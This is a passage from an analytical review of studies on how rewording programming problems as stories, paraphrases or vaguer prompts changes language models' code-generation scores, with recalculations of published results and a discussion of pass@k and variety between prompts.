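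Choosing the most successful wording for each problem after seeing the results raised average accuracy from 56.0% to 83.6%. On a second set of problems, a rule that chose the wording in advance raised accuracy only from 61.7% to 63.8%. The gain on code was close to zero, partly because the rule usually left code problems unchanged. StoryCoder's pass@10 resembles the first measurement because it counts a problem as solved if any of ten prompts worked, without requiring anyone to predict which one.

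In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) tried to make problems harder by rewriting them. Their rewriter changed the setting and removed familiar textbook phrases, and automatic checks rejected any version that changed the answer or named the algorithm. The rewriter kept revising each problem until a panel of four models failed to solve it.

They then gave the rewritten problems to twelve other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini-3.8-Flash, with one attempt each. Average accuracy fell from 86.0% to 56.4% on problems for which fast algorithms exist, and from 61.4% to 41.9% on NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. This does not contradict Jang and colleagues, because the rewriter was searching for wordings that cause failure. But it shows that a new setting does not generally help, and that wording still affects the scores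 of models much newer than those in the StoryCoder experiment.

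## What other studies of reworded problems found

Sayeedi and colleagues searched for wordings that make models fail, while Jang and colleagues designed a wording to help models succeed. Other teams have reworded programming problems and found effects ranging from large drops in performance to large gains. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the teams counted as a success.

### Story introductions for 100 LeetCode problems

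Roh and colleagues gave nine models one attempt at each of 100 LeetCode problems in its original wording and one attempt at the same problem with a story introduction that Llama 3.1 8B had written. On the original problems, scores ranged from 19 for Llama 3.1 8B to 95 for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

Roh and colleagues' summary of results lists higher scores with stories for eight of the nine models. The gains it lists include 20.7 percentage points for Qwen2.5-Coder and 25.7 for Llama. Only Claude-3.7-Sonnet did worse, by 26.6 points. The paper's separate scores for easy, medium and hard problems lead to a different conclusion.

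Adding up the scores for each difficulty level requires the number of problems at that level, which can be worked out from the scores on the original problems. With 33 easy, 50 medium and 17 hard problems, every percentage corresponds to a whole number of problems, and the totals match the published overall scores exactly. For example, Gemini-2.5-Flash solved 33 easy, 49 medium and 13 hard problems in their original form, 95 in total, and 31, 48 and 15 as stories, 94 in total.

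| Model | Originals solved | Stories solved | Change | Story score in the summary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 95 | 94 | −1 | 97.37 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 90 | 41 | −49 | 63.35 |
| DeepSeek-14B | 88 | 81 | −7 | 91.16 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 83 | 80 | −3 | 90.38 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 71 | 67 | −4 | 82.99 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 59 | 61 | +2 | 79.69 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 54 | 48 | −6 | 70.45 |
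| Claude-3-Haiku | 40 | 34 | −6 | 57.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | 22 | +3 | 44.68 |
| Mean | 66.6 | 58.7 | −7.9 | 75.3 |

By this count, stories helped two models slightly and hurt the other seven.

A score of 97.37% cannot be a number of solved problems out of 100, so the summary probably counts individual tests. If the grading software ran each program's tests in order and stopped at the first failure, every unsolved problem would add exactly one failed test, and every solved problem would add several passed ones. Gemini-2.5-Flash left six stories unsolved, and 222 passes with 6 failures give 97.37%. Llama left 78 unsolved, and 63 passes with 78 failures give 44.68%. The same calculation reproduces all nine story scores to two decimal places. This is an inference, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence, since only about one in 40 arbitrary percentages would fit Llama's 78 failures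 this closely.

If the inference is right, the summary subtracts a percentage of problems from a percentage of tests. Llama solved 22% of the stories but passed 45% of the tests that ran, and most of its apparent gain is the difference between these two measures. The largest gain in the paper's abstract, 35.3 points for Llama after a change to the examples, has the same flaw. The scores by difficulty show a rise from 19 problems to 31, or 12 points.

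The calculation also suggests that the grading was lenient. If the 94 stories Gemini-2.5-Flash solved account for at most 222 passed tests, each program was graded on fewer than 2.4 tests on average, far below LiveCodeBench's usual number. LeetCode statements usually show two or three examples, so the grader may have run little more than the examples in the prompt. That would raise the scores for both wordings.

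Roh and colleagues emphasise that stories helped on hard problems, raising Gemini-2.5-Flash's score by 11.7 points and Llama's by 23.5. There were only 17 hard problems, so these gains amount to two and four more problems solved. Even a change from one problem solved to five, with none lost, has a p-value of 0.125 in McNemar's test. Llama also went from solving six medium problems to solving two. Across the eight models other than Claude-3.7-Sonnet, the number of solutions went from 211 to 209 on easy problems, from 245 to 220 on medium ones and from 53 to 58 on hard ones. Stories may therefore do less harm on hard problems, but the evidence is weak.

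### Why Claude-3.7-Sonnet's score collapsed

Claude-3.7-Sonnet accounts for 49 of the 71 solutions lost. Without that model, the mean falls only from 63.6 to 60.9. Every model received the same stories, and Gemini-2.5-Flash solved 94 of them, so bad stories cannot explain Claude's losses.

Claude solved all 33 easy problems in their original form but only 16 (48.5%) as stories, almost the same rate as its 47.1% on hard stories. If the stories had made reasoning harder, its score should have fallen most on the hard problems. Claude also lost more than 50 problems under each of three other changes, one of which only added an irrelevant constraint. A fault in the procedure could produce this pattern. For example, the grading software may have failed to extract the code from some of Claude's replies, or the researchers may have asked for answers in a different format.

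But the example failures in Roh and colleagues' paper are real programming errors. In one problem, retold as a game, the program had to count passengers over 60, and Claude's code read each age one character too late in the record. In another, reworded in project-management terms, every three consecutive tasks had to include at least one high-priority task. Claude restated this rule correctly, then wrote code that raised every task to high priority and returned 13 instead of 3. Neither example comes from the story condition, so we can't tell from them how many of the 49 losses had the same cause.

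Roh and colleagues noticed that Claude's programs for the original problems usually contained explanatory comments, while those for the game versions had none. They suggest that writing comments helps the model reason. A change in the instructions for answering could also have removed the comments. Until someone checks both possibilities against Claude's complete replies, the drop from 90 to 41 is weak evidence about how stories affect performance.

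### Earlier tests, from 2023 and 2024

The earlier experiments used models that are now far behind the best, and two of the three tried to make the wording plainer or clearer. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators*, had good reason to suspect that GPT-4 was misreading Codeforces problems, because about 70% of its errors were wrong answers on the first test, which is usually an example from the problem statement.

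In one study, GPT-4 simplified each problem statement and then wrote a program from the simplified version. On easy problems published after its training data ended, its success rate fell from 11.54% to 11.14%. On problems rated 1,700 to 2,400, it stayed at zero. Asking GPT-4 to explain its algorithm before writing code raised its success rate on the easy problems to 16.21%.

This does not rule out misreading, because GPT-4 wrote the simplified statements and could have carried any misunderstanding into them. It was important that Huang and colleagues used only recent problems. GPT-4 solved 81.42% of the easy problems published before October 2021 but 11.73% of the later ones, so it had probably memorised many of the older problems or their solutions.

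In *Can docstring reformulation with an LLM improve code generation?*, Dainese, Ilin and Marttinen (2024) had a language model rewrite HumanEval's docstrings, the short texts in the code that describe what each function should do. They then gave the rewritten problems to several open models. They also tested rewriting on versions of HumanEval whose docstrings they had made worse to leave more room for improvement. Rewriting did not significantly change the scores in either case.

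Haller, Golde and Akbik (2024), in *PECC*, compared stories with neutral wording in both directions. They used 392 problems from Advent of Code, an annual series of programming puzzles told as a Christmas story, and 806 from Project Euler, a site with short mathematical problems. They then had neutral versions of the puzzles and story versions of the mathematical problems generated. The two strongest of their seven models scored as follows:

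| Model | Problems | Story, one attempt (%) | Neutral, one attempt (%) | Story, three attempts (%) | Neutral, three attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Advent of Code | 38.52 | 28.32 | 50.00 | 29.85 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Advent of Code | 37.76 | 41.33 | 51.28 | 46.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Project Euler | 5.33 | 7.20 | 6.95 | 8.19 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Project Euler | 4.59 | 5.58 | 6.08 | 7.07 |

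Haller and colleagues conclude that a story can help or hinder, depending on the problem. They suggest that the Advent of Code stories provide useful context, but that stories make precise mathematical problems ambiguous.

A simpler reading is that models did better with the original wording, whatever its style. On Project Euler, all seven models did better with the original than with the story version. On Advent of Code, where the original is a story, six models did better with the original than with the neutral version when given three attempts, and the seventh did equally well with both. The result was less clear with one attempt, since two models did better with the neutral version.

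Models could do better on the original problems because a rewrite may lose or distort a detail, and because a model may remember the original. Haller and colleagues confirmed that the commercial models had seen Advent of Code in training by showing that they could reproduce the puzzle for a given year and day. To isolate the effect of the story, researchers would have to rewrite each problem twice, once as a story and once in neutral language, and compare the two rewrites.

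### Stories that ask for an answer instead of a program

*The Imitation Game*, from September 2026, reports much larger gains from stories, but on a different task. It describes MIMIC, a system that turns Codeforces problems into exam-style questions for training models. Each question gives specific values, and the solver has to find the answer for those values rather than write a program that works for every permitted input.

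The rewriter, Qwen3.5-27B, combines a problem with a passage from an educational web page. In one original problem, the task is to find the lowest and highest total cost when different items can have different prices. In the new version, officials in a Texas county assign grants to butterfly species according to how often each appears in a survey. The instructions ban variable names, the word "algorithm" and any disclosure of the mathematical model behind the question, whereas Jang and colleagues told their rewriter to introduce the algorithm.

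The researchers compared the original statements with two kinds of rewrite. One removed the background story and kept only the task, and the other put the task into a new everyday story. Accuracy depended strongly on the difficulty of the problem:

| Codeforces rating | Original (%) | Story removed (%) | New story (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,200 | 46.6 | 55.1 | 48.6 |
| 1,200–1,599 | 32.2 | 44.4 | 45.8 |
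| 1,600–1,999 | 19.3 | 30.6 | 41.4 |
| 2,000 and above | 13.0 | 24.4 | 40.6 |
| All | 23.8 | 34.4 | 42.2 |

They also let a model write questions without tying them to the original task. Accuracy rose to 61.8%, which the researchers attribute to the questions being too easy. The solver was a Qwen3 model, though the paper gives its size as 32 billion parameters in one place and 8 billion in another.

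Removing the story raised accuracy at every difficulty level, by 8.5 to 12.2 points. Replacing it with a new story raised accuracy further on problems rated 1,600 or more, but was less effective than the bare task on the easiest ones. Accuracy can therefore improve without a story, and the contest wording may be part of the difficulty.

The researchers think contest wording leads the model to recall and write code when it should be working out the answer. It started writing code for 38.7% of the original statements and 0.7% of the new stories. On the originals, it was right 18.4% of the time when it wrote code and 27.2% when it did not.

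Writing code less often accounts for only a small part of the gain. If the model had never written code for the original problems, and had been as accurate on all of them as it was on those it answered without code, its accuracy would have been 27.2% instead of 23.8%. That difference is 3.4 of the 18.4 points gained with new stories. Even among answers without code, accuracy was 42.4% with new stories, compared with 27.2% for the originals.

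The values in the questions could explain some of the rest. On problems rated 2,400 or more, the model was right 24.1% of the time with values from the official Codeforces tests and 48.4% of the time with small values meant to be easy to check by hand. If the story questions contained more small values than the originals, that would have made them easier regardless of the story.

Both this study and StoryCoder reported their largest gains on Codeforces, but the proposed mechanism does not apply to StoryCoder. Wording that discourages a model from writing code may help when the task is to give an answer, whereas StoryCoder's solvers had to write a program.

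### Rewriting rules found by search

In *From Failing to Passing*, Akli, Akli and colleagues (2026) searched for small edits that make problem statements easier for a model to handle, rather than turning the problems into stories. Each edit follows a rule that names a pattern in the text, the change to make and any exceptions. One rule replaces mathematical symbols with plain English, so that a limit on N becomes "at least 1 and at most 200000". The rules may not add facts or hints.

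The search began with six handwritten rules and ran for ten generations. In each generation, GPT-5-mini revised the existing rule sets after seeing which problems they had helped and which they had harmed. GPT-4o-mini then applied the new rules to other problems, and a revised set was normally kept only if the solver got more of them right than before. Every run produced rules that explain technical terms, put symbols into words, spell out conditions that are either true or false, and replace descriptive function names with neutral ones.

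For example, one AtCoder problem gives a string of digits and asks for the sum of all the numbers that appear in it as unbroken sequences. For 379, these are 3, 7, 9, 37, 79 and 379, which add up to 514. The original states the task in mathematical notation, and the model Codestral 22B failed both tests. After the rewriter put the sum and the limits into words, the model's program passed.

The final test used 300 problems from LiveCodeBench and 300 from APPS, another collection of programming problems. Each solver first attempted the original wording, and the rewriter then changed only the problems that solver had failed. Claude Haiku 4.5 used the rules developed for Codestral.

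| Solver | Problems | Solved at first | Solved after rewriting failures | Share of failures fixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | LiveCodeBench | 106 | 129 | 11.9 |
| Codestral 22B | LiveCodeBench | 110 | 151 | 21.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | LiveCodeBench | 228 | 254 | 36.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | APPS | 32 | 54 | 8.2 |
| Codestral 22B | APPS | 47 | 82 | 13.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | APPS | 192 | 222 | 27.8 |

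These totals could only rise, because problems that a solver had already solved kept their original wording. If Akli and colleagues had rewritten all 300, some solved problems might have become failures. Codestral gained 41 LiveCodeBench problems, but it would have had no net gain if the new wording had also made it fail 41 of the 110 it had already solved. Like StoryCoder, the procedure mainly helps someone who already has tests.

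The solvers also had a second attempt at each problem they failed. They ran at temperature zero, where repeating the same prompt should give the same program, so the new text probably caused the new outcomes. But retrying the original wording at a higher temperature might also have fixed some of the failures. Akli and colleagues compared their rules with another kind of second attempt, in which the solver was given its faulty program and the error message. On LiveCodeBench, this fixed 9 problems for Qwen, 15 for Codestral and 20 for Claude, while the rules fixed 23, 41 and 26.

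The handwritten rules seem to have mattered. When the search started without any, it rediscovered the rule about mathematical symbols, but the resulting rules did not help on the test problems.

### Comparison by rewriter and measure

| Study | Change | Rewriter | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 2023 | Simplified statement | GPT-4, also the solver | One program | None |
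| Dainese and colleagues, 2024 | Reworded docstring | A language model | HumanEval tests | No significant change |
| Haller and colleagues, 2024 | Story to neutral, and neutral to story | A language model | One or three programs | Mostly down in both directions |
| Roh and colleagues, 2025 | Story introduction | Llama 3.1 8B | One program | Down for seven of nine models, by recalculation |
| Jang and colleagues, 2026 | Full story with an algorithm | Gemini-2.5-Flash or the solver | Any of ten programs | Up in 31 of 33 comparisons |
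| Akli and colleagues, 2026 | Small edits for clarity | GPT-4o-mini | Second program after a failure | Up, with losses not counted |
| *The Imitation Game*, 2026 | New everyday story | Qwen3.5-27B | One answer, no program | Up, most on hard problems |

The two studies that found clear gains in writing programs gave credit when a new wording led to a success, with little or no penalty when it caused a failure. Jang and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of ten programs passed, and Akli and colleagues kept every earlier success. When researchers reworded every problem and allowed one program per problem, they found no consistent gain.

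StoryCoder and *Chain-of-Code Collapse* therefore conflict less than their results suggest. Jang and colleagues found no advantage for stories at around one to four attempts, and Roh and colleagues allowed only one attempt. Roh and colleagues also used Llama 3.1 8B to write all their stories, and it was the least reliable rewriter under StoryCoder's more demanding instructions. A weak rewriter is not the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4, one of the strongest models of its time, gained nothing from its own simplified statements.

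## Whether varied wording alone raises the score

Jang and colleagues found that stories beat repeated sampling only when a model had more than a few attempts. Different wordings can produce this pattern even if none is better on average than the original, because each may work for a different set of problems.

### Why several wordings can beat one

Suppose a tester has one problem, a large pool of ways to word it, and k attempts. Let p be the chance that a program written from a given wording is correct. This chance may be high for some wordings and low for others. The tester can use the pool in two ways.

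The first is to draw a new wording for every attempt. Each attempt then succeeds with a probability equal to the average of p over the pool. The attempts are independent, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − mean p)^k

The second is to draw one wording and use it k times. All k attempts at a given wording fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Averaging over the wordings the tester might have drawn gives a chance of success of

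1 − E[(1 − p)^k]

where E stands for the average over the pool.

The second value is never larger than the first. For two or more attempts, a graph of (1 − p)^k against p curves upwards, and on such a curve the average height of several points is at least the height at their average position (Jensen's inequality). With k = 2, the difference between the two values equals the variance of p, a measure of its spread. With k = 1, the values are equal, so variety cannot raise pass@1.

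In the most extreme case, each wording either always succeeds or always fails. Suppose 40% of the wordings succeed. If a tester picks one wording at random and repeats it, the model has a 40% chance of solving the problem, no matter how many attempts it gets. If the tester instead tries five different wordings picked at random, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6^5, or 92%. Pass@1 is 40% in both cases.

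The effect is smaller when the wordings differ less. If the model succeeds 10% of the time on half the wordings and 70% of the time on the other half, the average is again 40%, but five attempts at one randomly chosen wording now have a 70% chance of at least one success. One attempt at each of five different wordings still has a 92% chance. If the model succeeds 40% of the time on every wording, the two methods are equally good.

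A low temperature makes repeated attempts more alike, which pushes p towards 0 or 1 and brings an experiment closer to the extreme case. StoryCoder used a low temperature of 0.2, so varied prompts could have raised the score substantially.

The inequality assumes that all the prompts come from the same pool, but a benchmark's original wording is not a random draw from the rewrites. If a model solves the original 60% of the time and the rewrites 40% of the time on average, five attempts at the original have a 99% chance of at least one success, compared with 92% for five rewrites. Rewrites that damage the problem can therefore cancel the benefit of variety.

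### Ten models and deliberately worse prompts

Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) collected data close to the extreme case in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*. (This is a different study from *From Failing to Passing*, which searched for helpful edits.) They generated one program per prompt using greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely next token.

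They tested eight open models with 6.7 to 34 billion parameters, along with GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, on HumanEval and on 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. GPT-5-mini changed each prompt in three ways. The first made the vocabulary vaguer, for example by replacing "sort" with "arrange" or giving a function a less informative name. The second deleted one explicit requirement, such as a limit on input size. The third added typos and damaged the formatting. The hidden tests stayed the same.

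Typing errors and damaged formatting made little difference on either set. The other two changes lowered scores on HumanEval but hardly moved the average on LiveCodeBench:

| Change | Problems | Average change (points) | Fail-to-pass, all ten models | Pass-to-fail, all ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaguer wording | HumanEval | −7.1 | 79 | 195 |
| Vaguer wording | LiveCodeBench | −0.2 | 411 | 430 |
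| Deleted requirement | HumanEval | −11.8 | 47 | 240 |
| Deleted requirement | LiveCodeBench | −0.9 | 294 | 387 |

Akli and colleagues attribute the contrast to the structure of the prompts. A HumanEval problem contains little more than the function's first line and a short description, so a lost detail may be impossible to recover. A LiveCodeBench problem often repeats the same information in the description, the limits, the input format and the examples.

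The small average changes on LiveCodeBench hide a large number of individual ones. GPT-5-mini scored 52.5% with the original wording and 52.5% with the vaguer wording, yet it gained 62 problems and lost 62 others. (The paper's table of gains and losses labels this model GPT-4o-mini, apparently by mistake.)

Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% with the original wording and 49.9% with the vaguer one. With the vaguer wording, it failed 64 problems it had solved before and solved 52 it had failed, a difference that chance could easily produce (p ≈ 0.3 in McNemar's test). Given one attempt at each wording, the model solves the original 539 problems plus the 52 new ones, which is 591 problems, or 56.0% of the set. If greedy decoding really returns the same program every time, a second attempt at the original wording would have left the score at 51.1%.

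A gain of five percentage points from a slightly worse prompt shows that pass@k can rise through variety, even when the wording is no better. It does not show that rewording is the best source of variety, because Akli and colleagues did not compare it with a second attempt at a higher temperature.

Some of the switches may also be unrelated to wording. Akli and colleagues write that repeating their experiment gives identical results, but commercial models do not always give the same output twice. For *Code Roulette*, Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues (2026) sent the same prompts to four models five times each at temperature zero. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash returned nearly identical programs, while Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B were less consistent. If Akli and colleagues had run their original prompts twice, they could have measured how many problems switch when the prompt stays the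 same.

Paleyes and colleagues also found that replacing words with synonyms or paraphrasing the whole prompt changed the structure of the programs. They did not test whether the programs were correct, so their results support only the first step of the argument, that new wording leads to different code.

### Why some worse prompts worked

Akli and colleagues examined two groups of newly solved LiveCodeBench problems by hand. One group was the 52 problems that Qwen2.5-Coder 7B solved only when the wording was vaguer. The most common explanations for these gains were a renamed variable and a more general term for something in the problem, with 14 cases each. The researchers believe the original names had led the model to recall a familiar but unsuitable solution.

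One of these problems concerns a chain of countries, each with its own currency. A traveller can exchange money from one country for money from the next, and the program must find the most money that can reach the last country. The program written from the original wording worked backwards along the chain, so money that arrived in a country could not move on. It returned 3 instead of 5. When the prompt called the currencies "resources" and the countries "entities", the program worked forwards and was correct. Akli and colleagues suggest that the word "currency" evoked a financial setting in which people reason backwards.

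The second group was the 54 problems that Claude Sonnet 4 solved only after a requirement was deleted. According to the analysis, in 21 of them the deleted line had led the model to read the input in the wrong format, and in 19 it had suggested the wrong algorithm.

For example, one problem asks for the shortest trip that visits every city in a road network without loops. The answer is twice the total length of the roads minus the longest path between two cities. The faulty program subtracted the longest single road instead, and returned 14 rather than 11. After GPT-5-mini deleted the line that limited road lengths to 10^9, the model wrote a correct program. Akli and colleagues think the large limit and a warning about overflow in the examples had led the model to the shortcut.

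These explanations are plausible but untested. The analysts knew which prompt had worked when they looked for a reason, and they did not examine the pass-to-fail problems in the same way. Since there were slightly more losses than gains, someone could probably find equally good reasons why precise words help. A direct test would be to change only the suspected word back and run the model again. Akli and colleagues call their findings hypotheses that need controlled experiments.

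They also report that 69 problems went from fail to pass for at least two models when the wording became vaguer, and take this as a sign that some original statements are misleading. But if each model's gains had fallen at random among the 1,055 problems, about 58 would still have been shared by two or more models. For deleted requirements, the same calculation gives 31 such problems, and there were 27.

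There were 15 problems on which at least three models gained from vaguer wording, compared with about 6 expected by chance. This is slightly better evidence of misleading statements, but the excess could also arise without them, because gains are most likely on problems of middling difficulty, and different models will often find the same problems borderline.

### Rephrasing with ten attempts or more

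The best direct evidence that plain rewording can raise pass@k comes from *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Four models each had ten attempts at every HumanEval problem, with either the original text every time or rephrased versions. In separate variants, the rephrasings came from the model being tested, a different model, or a group of four models.

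The best variant raised pass@10 by a relative 6.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, 7.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.7% for Qwen2.5 7B. These gains are somewhat inflated because each model's best variant was chosen from three after the results were known. Two of the variants also involved other models, which might have clarified the problems as well as reworded them. Translating each problem into Chinese and back, which is not meant to clarify anything, still gave GPT-4o-mini a relative gain of 5.7%.

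Wang and colleagues also prove a result that covers prompts of unequal quality. It makes two assumptions. One is that the chance of failure varies between prompts. The other is that replacing the original prompt with any single alternative never multiplies the share of unsolved problems by more than 1 + ε, whatever the number of attempts. Under these assumptions,

U_varied(N) ≤ (U_same(N) − U_same(∞)) / (1 + C_N) + U_varied(∞)

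Here U(N) is the share of problems still unsolved after N attempts, and U(∞) is the share that would stay unsolved with unlimited attempts. C_N grows with the number of attempts and the variation between prompts, and shrinks as ε grows. Useful prompts must therefore lead to different outcomes without making the problem much harder to solve. The proof gives only the rate at which C_N grows, so it cannot show how many points a set of paraphrases will add.

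Their experiments show that changing the text is not enough to raise the score. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, GPT-4o-mini solved 82.1% of the problems when given a hundred attempts at each with the original prompt. Adding lines from Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem *Jabberwocky* gave 81.6%, and the programs were as similar to one another as before. Adding varied advice on coding style, such as writing small reusable parts or avoiding changes to stored data, made the programs less similar and raised the score to 89.9%.

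In a comparison of five types of addition to the prompt, short ideas for solving the problem helped GPT-4o-mini most. Rephrasings helped less, and repeating the question word for word did not help at all. A solution idea adds variety, but it may also give the model a hint.

Raising the temperature can supply some of the same variety. When Wang and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 1.4 on HumanEval, ordinary repeated sampling generally improved as the temperature rose. The best pass@100 with varied style advice was only 2.6% above the best with repeated sampling, and solution ideas from another model were 1.3% ahead. Both leads are much smaller than most of the gains from rephrasing at a fixed temperature of 0.6, though they come from a different kind of prompt and from a hundred attempts, which leave less room to improve.

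On a set of mathematics problems, varied prompts also gave no consistent gain when Wang and colleagues scored only each model's most frequent answer. This method succeeds only if the right answer is the most common one, while pass@k requires it to appear only once. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) draws the same distinction and notes that most fields have no reliable way to check answers. Programming is an exception because tests can check the code.

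### Asking for different approaches

*GuidedSampling* (Handa, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) tries to vary the solutions directly. It first prompts the model to list concepts that could help with a problem, such as theorems or algorithms. Each request for a new concept includes the earlier suggestions, which discourages repeats. The model then writes several solutions based on each concept.

A model that is sampled repeatedly often keeps using the same approach. When Llama 3.2 3B wrote 100 programs for each HumanEval problem, it used an average of 2.75 different concepts per problem, and on more than a third of the problems it used only one. In an example from mathematics, 892 of 1,000 attempts relied on the same inequality, which consistently led to a wrong answer. With GuidedSampling, 77 of 1,000 attempts relied on it.

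Across three models, the method raised pass@50 by an average of 11.3% on HumanEval and 21.8% on the mathematics set. Handa and colleagues chose the number of concepts that gave the best score in each case, so a user who doesn't know the best number in advance should expect smaller gains.

One failure supports their explanation. Qwen2.5 3B produced only 1.13 concepts per HumanEval problem, and its score fell below that of repeated sampling. Most of its attempts had to follow a single concept, good or bad. When the same model worked from concepts listed by Llama, which averaged 7.58 per problem, it beat repeated sampling by 3.65%. But Llama's concepts may also have been better, so this result can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of help with the method.

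StoryCoder has the same difficulty. Each of its five stories can suggest a different algorithm, which makes it partly a way of listing approaches.

### StoryCoder's paraphrases

Jang and colleagues tested whether rewording alone could explain their results. They compared stories with plain paraphrases and with longer prompts that each contained five paraphrases of the same problem. The pass@10 scores were:

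| Solver | Problems | Repeated sampling (%) | Paraphrase (%) | Five paraphrases together (%) | Stories (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open models | HumanEval | 81.31 | 83.81 | 84.78 | 89.76 |
| Open models | LiveCodeBench | 26.36 | 27.22 | 27.64 | 32.22 |
| Open models | Codeforces | 18.01 | 19.25 | 21.02 | 27.41 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | HumanEval | 96.19 | 94.29 | 93.07 | 96.19 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | LiveCodeBench | 49.71 or 53.14 | 50.29 | 50.29 | 57.14 |
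| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Codeforces | 60.00 | 50.51 | 51.55 | 67.55 |

Averaged across the three sets, the open models' scores rose by 1.5 percentage points with paraphrases, 2.6 with five paraphrases together, and 7.9 with stories. Ordinary rewording therefore accounts for about a fifth of the gain from stories, and the longer prompts with five paraphrases account for about a third. This is the paper's strongest evidence that the benefit does not come from just any change of wording.

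The comparison is weaker evidence against variety in general. In describing it, Jang and colleagues do not say how many different paraphrases were used to generate the ten programs. If all ten came from the same paraphrase, the baseline had no more variety than repeated sampling. Likewise, putting five paraphrases into one prompt and sending it ten times lengthens the prompt but does not vary it between attempts.

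Ten paraphrases might lead to similar programs, because they all describe the same task in similar terms. Stories with different settings and algorithms could lead to a wider range of programs, and this variety may explain part of the score gap between paraphrases and stories.

Gemini's Codeforces score is also puzzling because it fell by 9.5 points with paraphrases, which should not happen if they kept everything the solver needed. Some paraphrases may have dropped a rule or a detail of the input format, in which case the baseline reflects missing information as well as varied wording. Half of the story prompts included the original statement, so the solver would still have had any details those stories left out.

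### The missing comparison

A better experiment would separate the type of text from the number of different texts. It would give a solver ten attempts under each of four conditions: one plain paraphrase repeated ten times, ten different paraphrases, one story repeated ten times, and ten different stories. The same rewriter would produce all the texts, and the original statement would appear in every prompt or in none. A fifth condition would sample repeatedly from the original wording.

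Each condition would need its own temperature, chosen on a separate set of problems. A fixed setting of 0.2 puts the repeated prompts at a disadvantage, because temperature is their only source of variety. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that solutions produced at low temperatures also appear at higher ones, so raising the temperature for the repeated prompts might add new solutions without losing many old ones.

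The researchers would report both pass@1, averaged over all the texts in a condition, and pass@10. If stories have a higher pass@1 than paraphrases, the typical story makes a correct program more likely, which variety cannot explain. If pass@1 is the same but ten different stories have a higher pass@10 than ten different paraphrases, the stories lead to more varied attempts. If stories and paraphrases score about the same on both measures, the story form adds nothing to ordinary rewording.

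Counting near-identical programs would also help. *Beyond pass@k* (2026) points out that two models can have similar pass@k scores even if one mostly repeats the same program. Generating several programs from each text would help more, because the researchers could then estimate p for each wording and use the two formulas to calculate how much of the gain variety alone should produce.

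## Whether the story improves reasoning or supplies the method

Plain paraphrases gave the open models only about a fifth of the gain that stories did. Greater variety may explain part of the difference, but the content of the stories could also matter, in two ways. A story may present the problem in a form that lets the solver use ability it already has. Or the rewriter may have worked out part of the solution and included it in the story, in which case the score partly measures the rewriter's ability.

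If the rewriter supplies the method, better programmers should write more helpful stories, and removing hints about the method from the stories should remove most of the benefit. If the story form itself helps, a hint-free story by any competent writer should help more than a hint-free paraphrase.

### How much a revealing rewrite can add

An early experiment shows how large an effect a hint can have. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) introduced DeepMind's system for contest programming and tested a small version of it on simplified problem statements. In one of the problems, *Mocha and Math* from Codeforces, the task is to make the largest number in a sequence as small as possible by using one operation any number of times. The operation selects a stretch of the sequence and replaces each number in it with the bitwise AND of that number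 and the one in the mirrored position within the stretch. Bitwise AND compares two numbers in binary and keeps a 1 only where both have one.

A bitwise AND never makes a number larger, so the best result is the AND of the whole sequence. For 3, 11, 3, 7, that is 3. Li and colleagues replaced the description with a one-sentence request for the bitwise AND of all the elements. Among 100,000 sampled programs, the share of correct ones rose from 12.3% to 55.5%. The share also rose for the other four problems in the test, in one case from 0.95% to 85.38% and in another only from 0.17% to 1.25%.

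The new sentence requires exactly the same outputs as the original, so the original tests still apply, but passing them doesn't show whether the solver had help. Most of the difficulty was in seeing that the repeated operations amount to one AND, which the new sentence states. The rewrite is therefore not faithful, even though the same programs solve both versions.

Naming only the type of algorithm is a weaker hint. AlphaCode's models accepted tags such as "brute force" or "number theory" with each problem. On one problem about prime numbers, Li and colleagues got 29 correct programs with the "number theory" tag and 9 with "brute force", from 2,048 samples each. Over the whole validation set, a model with a billion parameters solved 13.3% of the problems with each problem's true tags and 11.9% with one random set of tags per problem. It solved 13.5% with new random tags for every sample,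 so varying the tags helped about as much as using the correct ones.

The robot story's phrase "a classic dynamic programming puzzle" is this kind of label. The rewriting prompt also includes an instruction to explain the algorithm's logic, which could produce a hint more like the one for *Mocha and Math*.

Later models also benefit from hints. In *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024) had a model describe correct programs in words, then gave the descriptions to GPT-4o-mini along with the LiveCodeBench problems. Descriptions as short as 10 tokens raised its score significantly, and longer ones raised it further. In *Idea First, Code Later*, Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models one attempt at each of 83 contest problems. Adding an expert's explanation of the solution raised the average score from 23.2% to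 37.7%, and every model improved.

### Stronger and weaker story writers

In StoryCoder's main comparison, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote the stories for all eight open solvers. Jang and colleagues repeated the comparison with five other models writing the stories. The table gives the open solvers' average pass@10 with each writer's stories, next to the writer's own Codeforces score under repeated sampling. The Codeforces averages come from the later comparisons, so they differ slightly from those in the main comparison.

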